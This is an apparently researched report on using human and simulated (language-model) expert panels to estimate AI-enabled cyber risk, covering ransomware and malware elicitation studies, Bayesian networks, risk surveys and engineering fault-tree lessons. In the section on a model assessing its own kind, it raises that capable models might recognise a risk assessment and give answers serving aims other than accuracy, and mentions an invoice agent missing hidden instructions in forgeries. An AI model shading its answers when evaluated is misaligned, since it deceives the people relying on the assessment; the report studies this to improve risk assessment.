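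Discussion may have widened the gap. On the second puzzle, everyone in group A gave a higher private estimate than anyone in group B, after only one five-minute discussion of the first puzzle. If seven people were divided at random into groups of four and three, their estimates would separate this completely about one time in 17. But the organisers assigned people by employer, so the groups may have differed from the start. The two remaining members of group B gave the same final answer as each other on each of the last three puzzles. One of them wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network. Five people may therefore have provided little more than two independent opinions.

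Another weakness of the design was that participants saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, which some felt pushed them to raise their estimate each time. The question was also vague, so participants had to ask how well defended the target was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve each puzzle reliably or only once.

The estimates also apply only to criminals with full access to the model, who have either got round its safeguards or have their own copy, so using the workshop's figures for a well-guarded model would overstate the risk. If full access raised the chance of success from 25% to 60%, but only one group in five got it, the average chance would be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 25%, or 32%.

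### Fifty estimates per expert

The ransomware study was more thorough. In its scenario, a criminal group of about ten people with around $1 million attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability: the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks per group each year, six probabilities of success at particular steps, and two costs to the victim. The IDEA protocol requires four answers per estimate, so a full set of 50 estimates came to 200 numbers. The experts gave their estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between.

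This workload probably explains much of the refusal rate. It also explains why the researchers used a human panel for only one of their nine models and simulated experts for the other eight. But the work made the question clearer. In their companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues define solving a task as succeeding more than nine times in ten, which removes one of the workshop's ambiguities.

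The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew with the difficulty of the tasks the AI could solve. This may reflect real uncertainty about what advanced AI would do, but it is partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds 60% of the time, AI can raise its success rate by a factor of at most 1.67, whereas the number of attacks could increase tenfold. Moderate differences between estimates also compound when the model multiplies its factors.

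The researchers also checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between how wide the expert's ranges were and how far the expert's best guesses were from the group average. They call this measure *coherence to consensus*. It would be 1 if the ranges always widened with distance and about 0 if the two were unrelated. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so the experts varied a great deal in how they expressed uncertainty.

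Coherence to consensus doesn't measure calibration, because nobody knew the true values. Experts would lower their scores by giving answers like the invoice clerk's, with a narrow range around the correct 2.04% when everyone else says 1.08%. An expert who always made the same errors as the group, and was slightly less sure when straying from it, would score well. The measure may help identify experts to question further, but it would be a poor basis for weighting experts' answers.

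It can be hard to tell whether an odd answer is a mistake or reflects what the expert believes. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was only a third of the supplied baseline. The researchers suggest that the expert may have overlooked the baseline, but the expert could also have thought it was wrong. For example, if the supplied baseline is 200 criminal groups, an expert might believe there are really 50 and that AI would raise this to 67. The expert expects an increase of about a third, but an analyst who compares 67 with 200 would record a fall of two-thirds. Asking each expert for their own baseline, as suggested earlier, would avoid this.

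Another expert gave the same estimate for one quantity at every level of AI capability. The expert may have been careless, or may have believed that AI capability doesn't affect that quantity. A facilitator who had first asked which quantities the expert thought AI capability affects would know which explanation was right.

### Arguments that belonged in the graph

The experts gave reasons as well as numbers, and many of those reasons concerned causes that the model didn't show separately.

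| Quantity | Why AI might raise it a lot | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | Newcomers could reuse old ransomware code | Groups need a reputation, and one ransomware gang asked its partners for a deposit of one bitcoin |
| Attacks per group | AI could automate the slow technical work | More attacks attract attention |
| Movement through the victim's network | AI could do hours of trial and error | Trial and error can set off alarms |
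| Chance that the victim pays | AI could find more damaging data and write more persuasive demands | Company policy and professional negotiators matter more |
| Cost of recovery | Deeper intrusions do more damage | Small companies have few internal barriers, so intruders already reach most of the network |

Payment was one of the points the panel disagreed on most. Some experts doubted that a benchmark of programming skill gives any information about negotiation skill. They noted that older language models tended to be either good at everything or bad at everything, but newer training methods can make a model excellent at technical work without improving its writing.

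The comments on recovery suggest that the ransomware model is missing an arrow from the depth of an intrusion to its cost, since intruders who get further into a network may cause more expensive damage. The model treats each step as a success or failure, so it has no variable for depth. An expert can still allow for depth by giving a higher cost at higher levels of AI capability, and the total may then be about right. But if a company divided its network into sealed sections, intrusions would become both rarer and shallower, and the model would count only the benefit of their being rarer. Murray and colleagues list the success-or-failure assumption among their limitations and recommend modelling partial success in future.

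### When AI systems outgrow the benchmark

To estimate the risk from the AI of the time, the researchers had to place real systems on their scale of difficulty. The scale assumes that a system that can solve one task can also solve every easier one, but real systems often can't. The ransomware study used Cybench for some quantities and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards, for others. BountyBench has no difficulty ranking, so the researchers ranked 47 of its tasks with the help of a language model. The best system in the published results had solved five of them, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from the easiest.

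The researchers added these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting with the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than that. Since 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them. The human panel had considered just five BountyBench tasks, so the researchers rounded down again to the nearest of those. Their paper ranks the chosen task 13th in one place and 16th in another. If it was 16th, they should have chosen the task ranked 3rd under their rule.

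Rounding mattered on Cybench too. In October 2025 the best score the researchers used was 55%, which on their scale meant solving puzzles that take the fastest human team about 45 minutes. The nearest easier puzzle the human panel had considered takes 11 minutes. The panel's figures for the AI of late 2025 therefore describe a system noticeably weaker on this benchmark than the one that scored 55%.

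Those figures quickly became dated. In May 2024 GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, solved 12.5% of Cybench, and the best score then more than quadrupled in about a year and a half. AI has improved a great deal since October 2025. The researchers presented their estimates for a system that solves every task as a look ahead, but those estimates probably now describe current AI better than the ones labelled state of the art.

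When the best systems have mastered a benchmark, the mapping gives the same estimate to every system beyond its hardest task, however much those systems differ. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues accept only benchmarks on which the best systems still score well below the maximum, so a saturated benchmark needs replacing. The panel must then answer every question again. With nine experts, that takes 450 estimates per round for one of the nine models.

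The experts' answers were also least settled at the top of the scale, so the mapping is weakest for the systems that people now use. The workshop's two groups were 34 percentage points apart on the hardest puzzle and one point apart on the easiest. In the ransomware study, the human panel's distribution of total risk had a longer tail at higher levels of capability, meaning the experts gave more probability to very large losses.

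The researchers took the baseline, meaning what criminals achieve without AI, mostly from records two or three years old. As more attackers adopt AI, new records will no longer show this, so each update will have to rely on older data or on experts' guesses.

One remedy would be to put a variable between the benchmark and the attack, such as how much of an intrusion the AI can carry out unaided. The panel would estimate once how each level of this variable affects the ten quantities. When a benchmark stopped being informative, the panel would only need to estimate how scores on the new one relate to those levels, which might take five questions instead of 50. Murray and colleagues mention intermediate factors as a way to combine several benchmarks, and such factors could also keep the estimates usable for longer. The malware workshop paper proposes replacing puzzles with tests that resemble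 the real step, such as trials of people working with and without AI.

### A network for setting limits

Jackson and colleagues began with the limits that AI companies had published for cyber risk and found that most depended on yes-or-no tests of capability and on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". One of the few exceptions came from Magic, which develops AI for programming. It set one of its limits at a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure.

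Jackson and colleagues propose calculating the probability that a limit has been crossed and updating it as evidence arrives. The invoice company did something similar when it used a simulation to estimate a one in five chance of paying more than 3% of forgeries. A Bayesian network can also show which causes are more likely given that a limit has been crossed, and which safeguard would most reduce the probability of crossing it.

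Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their example. They searched reports from companies, police forces and researchers for variables such as how convincing AI-written messages are, how well attackers can personalise them, and how good email filters are. The illustrative network ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email. It would need more variables to estimate losses, because many people who open such an email never hand over money or a password. They present the network as a demonstration and report no elicited probabilities, so it shows what a structure might look like but not whether experts would agree with it.

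One of their proposals needs care. They suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observed cases, with more cases for an expert who is more confident. Suppose an expert thinks 30% of employees would click on a link in an AI-written email, and the analyst counts this as 20 cases. The company then tests 100 employees and 54 click, which matches the rate in one study of automated, personalised phishing that Jackson and colleagues cite. The new estimate is

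(0.3 × 20 + 54) / (20 + 100) = 50%.

If the expert had been more confident and the analyst had counted the estimate as 200 cases, the result would have been 38%, and the test would have corrected much less of the error. Since experts' ranges tend to be too narrow, the number of cases should depend on the expert's accuracy on seed questions rather than their confidence.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities for such a network. They add that someone still has to decide how much risk is intolerable, and that the people who would suffer from AI-assisted attacks have little say in that decision.

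### Rating risks without a graph

The survey by Saeri and colleagues had by far the largest panel. Experts rated the risks they knew about, spreading their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period from late 2025 to late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to civilisation that is hard to measure, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts considered one future in which organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks and another in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". These are the panel's average probabilities of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity:

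| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

With no new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had an average estimated probability of catastrophe of at least 10%, and even with pragmatic safeguards none fell below 5%. These probabilities are high, but they depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. Estimates already put the damage from cybercrime in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so an increase that killed nobody could pass the $100 billion threshold for catastrophe. Forecasters in earlier tournaments, which used a much stricter standard of around 800 million deaths, gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. In the paper's summary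 of its scale, "severe" losses stop at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones start at $100 billion, so it is unclear where a $50 billion loss belongs.

The probability of at least one catastrophe can't be worked out from the survey, and Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer it. The five averages in the table, taken at face value, would put it at 63% if the catastrophes were independent, 21.5% if the less likely ones happened only when the most likely one did, and 90% if no two ever happened together. A causal graph would help to choose between these figures because it would show which risks share causes.

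It would also separate causes from effects. Competition between developers is on the list because it may lead them to release unsafe systems. It harms people mainly by worsening other listed risks, such as dangerous capabilities. Those capabilities in turn make weapons and cyberattacks easier, and Saeri and colleagues accept that these two categories overlap. An expert who imagines a race between developers ending in an AI-designed weapon could reasonably count the same catastrophe three times, under competition, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

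The figures for pragmatic safeguards have a related weakness. They are meant to predict the effect of an intervention, but the survey doesn't specify the intervention. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid anchoring the experts, and acknowledge that each expert may have imagined a different set of policies. A government can therefore learn from the fall from 21.5% to 12% that experts expect safeguards to help, but not which ones.

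The large panel is more informative about how far experts agree. When Saeri and colleagues asked panel members to name the three risks that worried them most, the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on 26.8% of lists. If the choices had been spread evenly, each risk would have appeared on 12.5%. The experts agreed more about who is exposed. They considered members of the public and users of AI the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose systems.

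Unlike the cyber studies, the survey also covers ordinary uses of AI. The experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to loss of privacy, discrimination and over-reliance on AI, and finance as highly vulnerable to fraud and to security flaws and failures in AI systems. The invoice company could use these ratings to decide to examine its payment agent more closely, but not to choose between improving the filter and hiring another reviewer, because nobody asked the experts how a fraud gets through.

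## Using language models as simulated experts

The nine human experts in the ransomware study covered only one of its nine attack models. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, reports in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that this model cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues used *simulated experts*, language models prompted to answer elicitation questions in place of human specialists.

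Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, later put the human panel's questions to five simulated experts running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The run took 11 minutes and cost $11. At that price, an analyst can rerun a panel with one piece of evidence removed to see how much the answers depended on it. This isn't possible with people, because they can't forget what they have read or what they answered the first time.

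### Personas, reasons and rounds

The analyst first writes several *personas*, which are short descriptions of imaginary specialists. One of the five in Murray and colleagues' methodology paper is a "red team operator" who has staged attacks on large companies and cares about what works in practice. The analyst gives each persona to a separate copy of the model in its instructions. Each copy then works in two stages. In the first, it analyses the benchmark task and what else an AI system that can solve it could do. In the second, it sets a lowest and a highest plausible figure, looks for signs of over- or underconfidence, considers what the figure would mean in practice, and gives a final estimate with reasons. The analyst then averages the five estimates.

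Murray and colleagues tried adding a second round, but it didn't noticeably improve the estimates, so they used one. This isn't surprising, because discussion helps a human panel when its members know different things, as the clerk and the fraud investigator do, and five personas running on one model all have the same knowledge. Lorenz and Fritz kept the rounds of a Delphi study. Another copy of the model acts as mediator and summarises the first estimates and reasons without names, and the panellists then revise their estimates.

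### Comparison with the human ransomware panel

For the probabilities in the ransomware model, the simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, their estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the model multiplies the quantities. If a simulated panel's estimates of the number of groups, the attacks per group and the loss per attack are each half the human estimates, the expected damage is an eighth as large. In the full model, the human estimates in some cases implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated estimates did.

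The simulated experts also differed less from one another than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues suspect that the personas were too similar, though the simulated experts may have had good reason to agree. Human experts assigned more probability to very large losses as the imagined AI system became more capable, while the simulated experts' uncertainty followed no clear pattern.

For some quantities, the simulated experts gave a lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one. This contradicts the prompt's premise that the AI system could also solve every easier task. The model may have responded to how closely each task resembled the attack. But the researchers' ranking of the tasks by difficulty could be wrong, and the human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to make their estimates rise steadily with difficulty.

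SaferAI had run four checks beforehand, described in a separate report by Quarks and colleagues. Murray and colleagues report that the model could distinguish hard hacking puzzles from easy ones by their descriptions, estimated more uplift from harder puzzles, and adjusted its estimates sensibly for stronger attackers and better defences. Its estimates also matched those of one of the two groups in the malware workshop, apparently the more cautious group B. In another check, estimates for the same AI systems based on two different benchmarks were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. That check would not detect a consistent error, such as a panel always estimating half the true number of criminal groups.

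### Testing estimates that nobody can check

Nobody can observe the true probability that a certain kind of criminal group breaks into a certain kind of company, so Lorenz and Fritz look for conditions that any reliable estimator must meet. It should be accurate and well calibrated on similar questions with known answers, and it should improve when given relevant evidence and get worse without it. They reject an estimator that fails either condition, and treat agreement with human panels and sensible reasons only as supporting evidence.

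For questions with known answers, they used Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, a benchmark based on 1,507 real software flaws. Each one publishes the success rates of 10 to 23 AI agents, an agent being a model plus the software that lets it run commands. Lorenz and Fritz hid one success rate, showed a panel of five personas the remaining ones with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing figure. These are the results for GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with errors in percentage points:

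| Benchmark | Correlation with the true rates (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Average error (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Average error from guessing the mean of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

To measure calibration, Lorenz and Fritz sorted the predictions into ten bands and compared the average prediction in each band with the average true rate. The typical gap was between 1.6 and 4.1 points. On Cybench and BountyBench, with only 40 tasks each, a perfectly calibrated panel could have a gap that large by chance. On CyberGym, the miscalibration was small but not explained by chance. The panellists' ranges were worse, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz also tested three open-weight models, and two of them,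 GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the two models in the table.

The models could have memorised the Cybench results, because an early version of the benchmark came out before their training data ended. But when Lorenz and Fritz asked the models for the scores without any other information, the average errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, about three to four times the panels' errors. The panels were also nearly as accurate on agents whose results appeared after the training data ended. BountyBench and CyberGym came out too late for either model to have seen them.

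Hiding the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks lowered the correlation sharply, to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. An uninformed panel should get negative correlations here, because withholding a high score lowers the average of the scores that remain, so anyone who guesses near that average will guess low when the truth is high. On BountyBench, the correlation within each type of task was 0.30 without the names and descriptions and 0.71 with them. The 0.97 in the table is higher partly because the panel could see that fixing a flaw is much easier for agents than detecting one.

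Most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' names. The names evidently gave the panels access to information about which AI systems were stronger, which is most of what the test requires. The task is like estimating how well one company's invoice filter works from the results for nineteen others. It doesn't test a panel's knowledge of how forgers choose their targets or what happens in a busy week. The largest deviation on CyberGym came where the hidden agent outperformed every agent shown to the panel. An assessor faces the same situation with each new AI system that outperforms its predecessors.

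### Repeating three human studies

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the malware workshop, the ransomware panel and a study of melting ice sheets. Fritz co-authored the ransomware study. In the malware workshop, the two human groups had differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates were 5.0 points from those of group A, the less cautious group, while Opus 4.1's were 12.8 points away and generally higher. SaferAI's simulated experts had apparently matched the other group. An analyst could therefore cite agreement with human experts to support either group's estimates, and nobody knows which group was right.

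The ransomware panels differed most on quantities. These are the median estimates for an AI system that can solve the hardest benchmark task, with the total calculated by multiplying the two medians:

| | Baseline given to the panel | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attacks per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attacks | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

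The estimated number of attacks changes by a factor of 19 depending on which of two leading models is used. Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose quantity estimates tended to be lower than the human panel's, while Opus 4.1's were far higher. An analyst therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that language models always estimate too low.

The written reasons didn't explain the gap. Both panels mentioned the same limits on criminal groups, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but estimated their effects very differently. Lorenz and Fritz sorted 1,862 human and simulated reasons into 11 patterns. After they controlled for the panel and the question, the patterns explained only about 2% of the variation in the estimates.

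The models' fuller reasoning was more useful in another case. The ransomware worksheet gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The question was meant to be about the average payment, and the human panel read it that way. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel instead started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. A risk model that multiplied this figure by the chance of payment would count the 30% twice. In the Opus 4.1 panel, the $165,000 calculation appeared only in the text the model generated before answering, not in the reasons it gave the mediator. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten simulated experts started within 6% of $550,000.

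The second round made the mistake worse in one panel. The only Opus 4.1 persona that had read the question correctly lowered its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom". The equivalent GPT-5.1 persona kept its estimate and noted that the others had probably included the chance of payment in theirs. Simulated panels can evidently conform to a wrong majority, as human experts might.

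Both models' ice-sheet projections were close to those of the human experts for some near-term cases, but under strong warming their medians for 2050 were about half the human median. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Lorenz and Fritz then gave GPT-5.1 measurements made after the human study, and its medians fell by 11% to 28%. The new measurements differed from the earlier trend by only a few tenths of a millimetre, yet one projection for 2300 fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. The evidence clearly changed the panel's projections, but Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the change was the right size.

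### Ten personas are not ten experts

Personas are supposed to give a simulated panel the variety that a human panel gets from its members' different careers. In the ransomware study's first round, two personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After mediation, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Replacing the five security specialists in the malware study with five identical "superforecasters" changed the average estimates by only 2 or 3 points.

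Adding personas therefore does little to cancel a model's errors. If the errors of ten personas have a correlation of 0.8, the formula given earlier for panel size shows that the variance of their average is 0.8 + 0.2/10, or 82%, of the variance of a single persona's estimate. Averaging about 1.2 independent experts would reduce the variance by the same amount. Using several companies' models should help more, but they learn from much of the same text, so they will also share some errors.

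Human experts have often read that text too. If published reports on invoice fraud leave out busy weeks, a simulated panel and a human one may both arrive at 1.08%, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round estimates and the disagreement between models, because mediation narrows the final spread without making the estimates more certain.

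### Starting estimates that data can correct

A safer approach is to treat a language model's answer as a *prior distribution*, a description of which values are plausible before any data arrive. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, did this for simple medical models in which each measurement has a weight. They used 100 wordings of the same request to ask a language model for its best guess of each weight and its uncertainty. They combined the answers into one distribution, then updated it with patient data.

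Their best test used private records of 78 people with dementia, which the language models could not have seen in training. The aim was to detect urinary tract infections from sensors in the home, and a health professional had to analyse a urine sample to confirm each case. The detector reached good accuracy more than six months earlier in the study with the language model's priors than with a prior that contained no medical knowledge. This is a weak comparison, since a doctor's estimates would also have beaten a prior with no medical knowledge. Newer models have since replaced the ones used, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, and may well do better.

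Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, got less encouraging results when they imitated human elicitation procedures to obtain priors from language models. According to Jackson and colleagues, the priors were informative but varied between models and favoured well-documented settings, which probably don't include an accounts department.

For the invoice company, about a hundred test forgeries would soon correct a bad prior about the reviewer, just as testing employees corrected the expert's estimate in the phishing example. No such test exists for the number of ransomware groups that a future AI system would attract, so an error in an estimate of that number would remain.

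### Proposing and criticising arrows

All the panels above estimated probabilities for models whose structure people had already chosen, so even good estimates don't show that a language model can draw the causal graph.

In *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025) tested whether language models could identify causal links in a dataset on 400 people's sleep, health and work. One model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude, assessed possible links between the variables. A second model then criticised the results and looked for common causes. It confirmed 10 of the 12 links, but this is weak evidence that the links are correct, because the two models had probably learned from similar text.

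The second model's criticism was more valuable because it included several possible common causes missing from the dataset, such as depression, income and whether people could adjust their working hours. A statistical method limited to the recorded variables couldn't have identified them. The one used for comparison also produced implausible arrows from occupation to age and gender.

Shaposhnyk and colleagues had no correct graph to compare the language models' graph with. They report that the language models' graph had lower entropy than the others, so its predictions were more definite, but a wrong graph can also give definite predictions. The human graph is a poor benchmark too, because the people who drew it had limited knowledge of the subject.

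Other researchers have used benchmarks with known graphs. Shaposhnyk and colleagues cite a system that combined statistical methods with a language model and reached between 65% and 98% accuracy. Such scores are hard to interpret when the correct graphs have been public for years, because a language model might reproduce them from memory. The eight-variable lung disease network used in the crowd experiment described earlier, for example, dates from 1988 and appears in many textbooks. Lorenz and Fritz's check for memorised scores would also work here: the researcher would ask for the arrows of a named network without describing its variables, then compare the result with the model's performance on an unpublished graph of similar size. An invoice company that has confirmed its own graph with test forgeries could supply the unpublished graph.

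### When a model assesses its own kind

Jackson and colleagues raise the further objection that the simulated expert may be the same kind of system as the one it is assessing, which isn't a problem when the subject is a volcano or an ice sheet. If the invoice agent and the simulated panel run on the same model, and that model doesn't notice hidden instructions in forged invoices, the agent will accept such forgeries and the panel will probably leave them out of its estimate. Jackson and colleagues also worry that more capable models may recognise when they are part of a risk assessment and give answers that serve some aim other than accuracy.

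Using a different company's model reduces the first problem, except for weaknesses that all language models share. A partial test for bias is to run the panel twice on the agent's full test results, changing only the name of the model the agent is said to run on. If the estimated risk is lower when the panel's own model is named, something other than the evidence is affecting the answer, although a biased model that recognised the test could still pass it.

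Because human experts are so scarce, Jackson and colleagues don't think the objection rules out simulated ones. They recommend validation, a mix of methods and human oversight. They also note that policymakers may trust a simulated panel less than a human one, even if the simulated panel is more accurate.

### Where simulated experts are useful

Simulated experts should be scored on seed questions, just as human experts should. Detecting a small difference in calibration takes 1,546 judgements, which is far too many for a human expert, but a language model can make them in an afternoon. However, it is difficult to find enough independent questions whose answers aren't in the model's training data. The analyst should also repeat the scoring for each new model, since the old score was for a different one.

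Until such scores exist for questions about harm, a simulated panel shouldn't decide whether a risk is below a limit. It can still help a human panel. For about $11, a facilitator can test a questionnaire and find ambiguities like the one about ransom payments before nine experts spend weeks on it. The facilitator can also have several models estimate every quantity, and reserve the experts' time for those where the models disagree and the decision depends on the answer. The experts should give their first estimates before seeing the simulated ones, which could otherwise anchor them.

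Language models are probably most useful for suggesting causes that the panel has missed. In the study of online consultations described earlier, six of the 15 common causes came only from the researchers' graph, and a language model can draw on far more literature than a research team has time to read. After the fraud investigator has finished an unprompted graph, the facilitator could ask a model what might make the filter and the reviewer fail in the same week. It might list heavy workload, a shared supplier database, staff holidays and a forger who has studied both checks. The model would have no record of somebody at this company loosening the filter's settings when the queue gets long, but "heavy workload" might remind the clerk that this happens. The panel would then ask for a mechanism and evidence for each suggestion.

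## Learning from failures of expert judgement in engineering

Engineers were building causal models from expert judgement decades before anyone could ask a language model the same questions. Accidents exposed some of their mistakes, and researchers found others by removing parts of a diagram to see whether anyone noticed, or by having several teams analyse the same plant.

### Missing causes go unnoticed

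In 1978 three psychologists published experiments with a fault tree for a car that won't start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiments and gives the main figures. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief, and a seventh for all other problems. College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures fell under each branch. Some saw a tree with three of the six named branches missing.

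Students with the full tree gave 39.0% to starting system, ignition and mischief together and 7.8% to "all other problems". Students whose tree left out those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "all other problems" if they noticed the gaps. They put 14.0% there and spread the rest over the branches they could see. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average.

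| Group | Branches removed | "Other" should be | "Other" was | Missing share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems slightly harsh, since the mechanics recovered two-fifths of the missing share and the students only a sixth, although the groups of mechanics were too small for a reliable comparison. Even so, the mechanics missed more than half of it. The experiment measures consistency rather than knowledge of cars, because the correct answers are what people said when they saw the full tree.

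These questions fixed the total at 100 failures, so a missing branch could only inflate the others. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. This is more worrying for a risk model because an omission can make the whole system look safer. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a republication of the original paper, also reports that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. A facilitator who draws five boxes for attacks on an AI agent and one for staff mistakes may therefore get higher estimates for attacks, regardless of what the panel knows.

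*Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. Causes that don't come to mind may seem unlikely, people may assign an unlisted cause to a listed branch, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The experiment identified the first as a broad threat to estimates of likelihood and found that the second worsened the problem in some cases. The panel therefore has to search for particular causes, not just add a box marked "other". For example, a facilitator could ask what would make two safeguards fail in the same week.

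### Safeguards fail together

In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables. The cables controlling the reactor's safety systems ran close together, and Slovic and colleagues report that the fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. If each system had an independent 1% chance of failing when needed, all five would fail together once in ten billion times. But the failures are not independent if one fire can reach all five systems, so that calculation is useless.

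Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. One simple way to allow for it is the *beta-factor model*, which assumes that a fixed fraction β of each component's failures also disables every copy of it. If a component fails with probability *q*, the chance that all *n* copies fail is roughly

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ.

Suppose a pump fails 1% of the time and 10% of its failures have a cause that also disables its backups. Two pumps then fail together about 0.108% of the time, nearly eleven times as often as the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. Adding a third pump only reduces this to 0.100%, whereas it would cut the rate a hundredfold if failures were independent. A company that adds similar safeguards can therefore gain very little safety for the money it spends.

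The beta factor can correct the total without anyone knowing the common cause, but a model that uses it can't predict what will happen if the plant moves the cables apart. A causal graph can, because it includes the cause as a variable, as the invoice graph includes busy weeks. Records pooled from nuclear plants suggest where to look for such variables. When every copy of a component failed, the main causes were human actions in design or operation rather than manufacturing defects.

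Analysts can also overcorrect for common causes. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes how ten teams analysed the system that supplies backup cooling water at the Grohnde reactor in Germany. One participant's report, *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), warns that applying data from one system to another with a different number of backups can give extremely pessimistic results. For example, an event that disabled both pumps at a two-pump plant might have left one running at a four-pump plant, so an analyst who applied the first plant's failure rate to the second would overstate the risk.

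### Analysts disagree about the same plant

The Grohnde exercise was one of a series run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews four of them, on systems reliability, common-cause failures, human reliability and sequences of events. Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human reliability exercise (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*). *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that the eleven teams in a further exercise, on chemical hazards from 1988 to 1990, reached very different results and that the organisers couldn't trace the reasons in enough detail.

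The ASSURANCE project (1998–2001) set out to trace uncertainties in risk analysis. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven experienced teams analysed the same ammonia store. The teams received the same documents, visited the site and shared the answers to their questions. Six of them estimated how often each of eleven accidents would happen, and their estimates still differed by factors of up to about 25,000.

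The organisers then asked the teams to recalculate with the same pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for five of the accidents:

| Accident | First estimates | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Break in a 10-inch pipe for refrigerated ammonia | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break in a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
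| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

For the 10-inch pipe, the teams had mostly been answering different questions. One had analysed 10 metres of pipe and others up to 900 metres. One had assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was always in use. Once they agreed on these points, nearly all of the disagreement disappeared.

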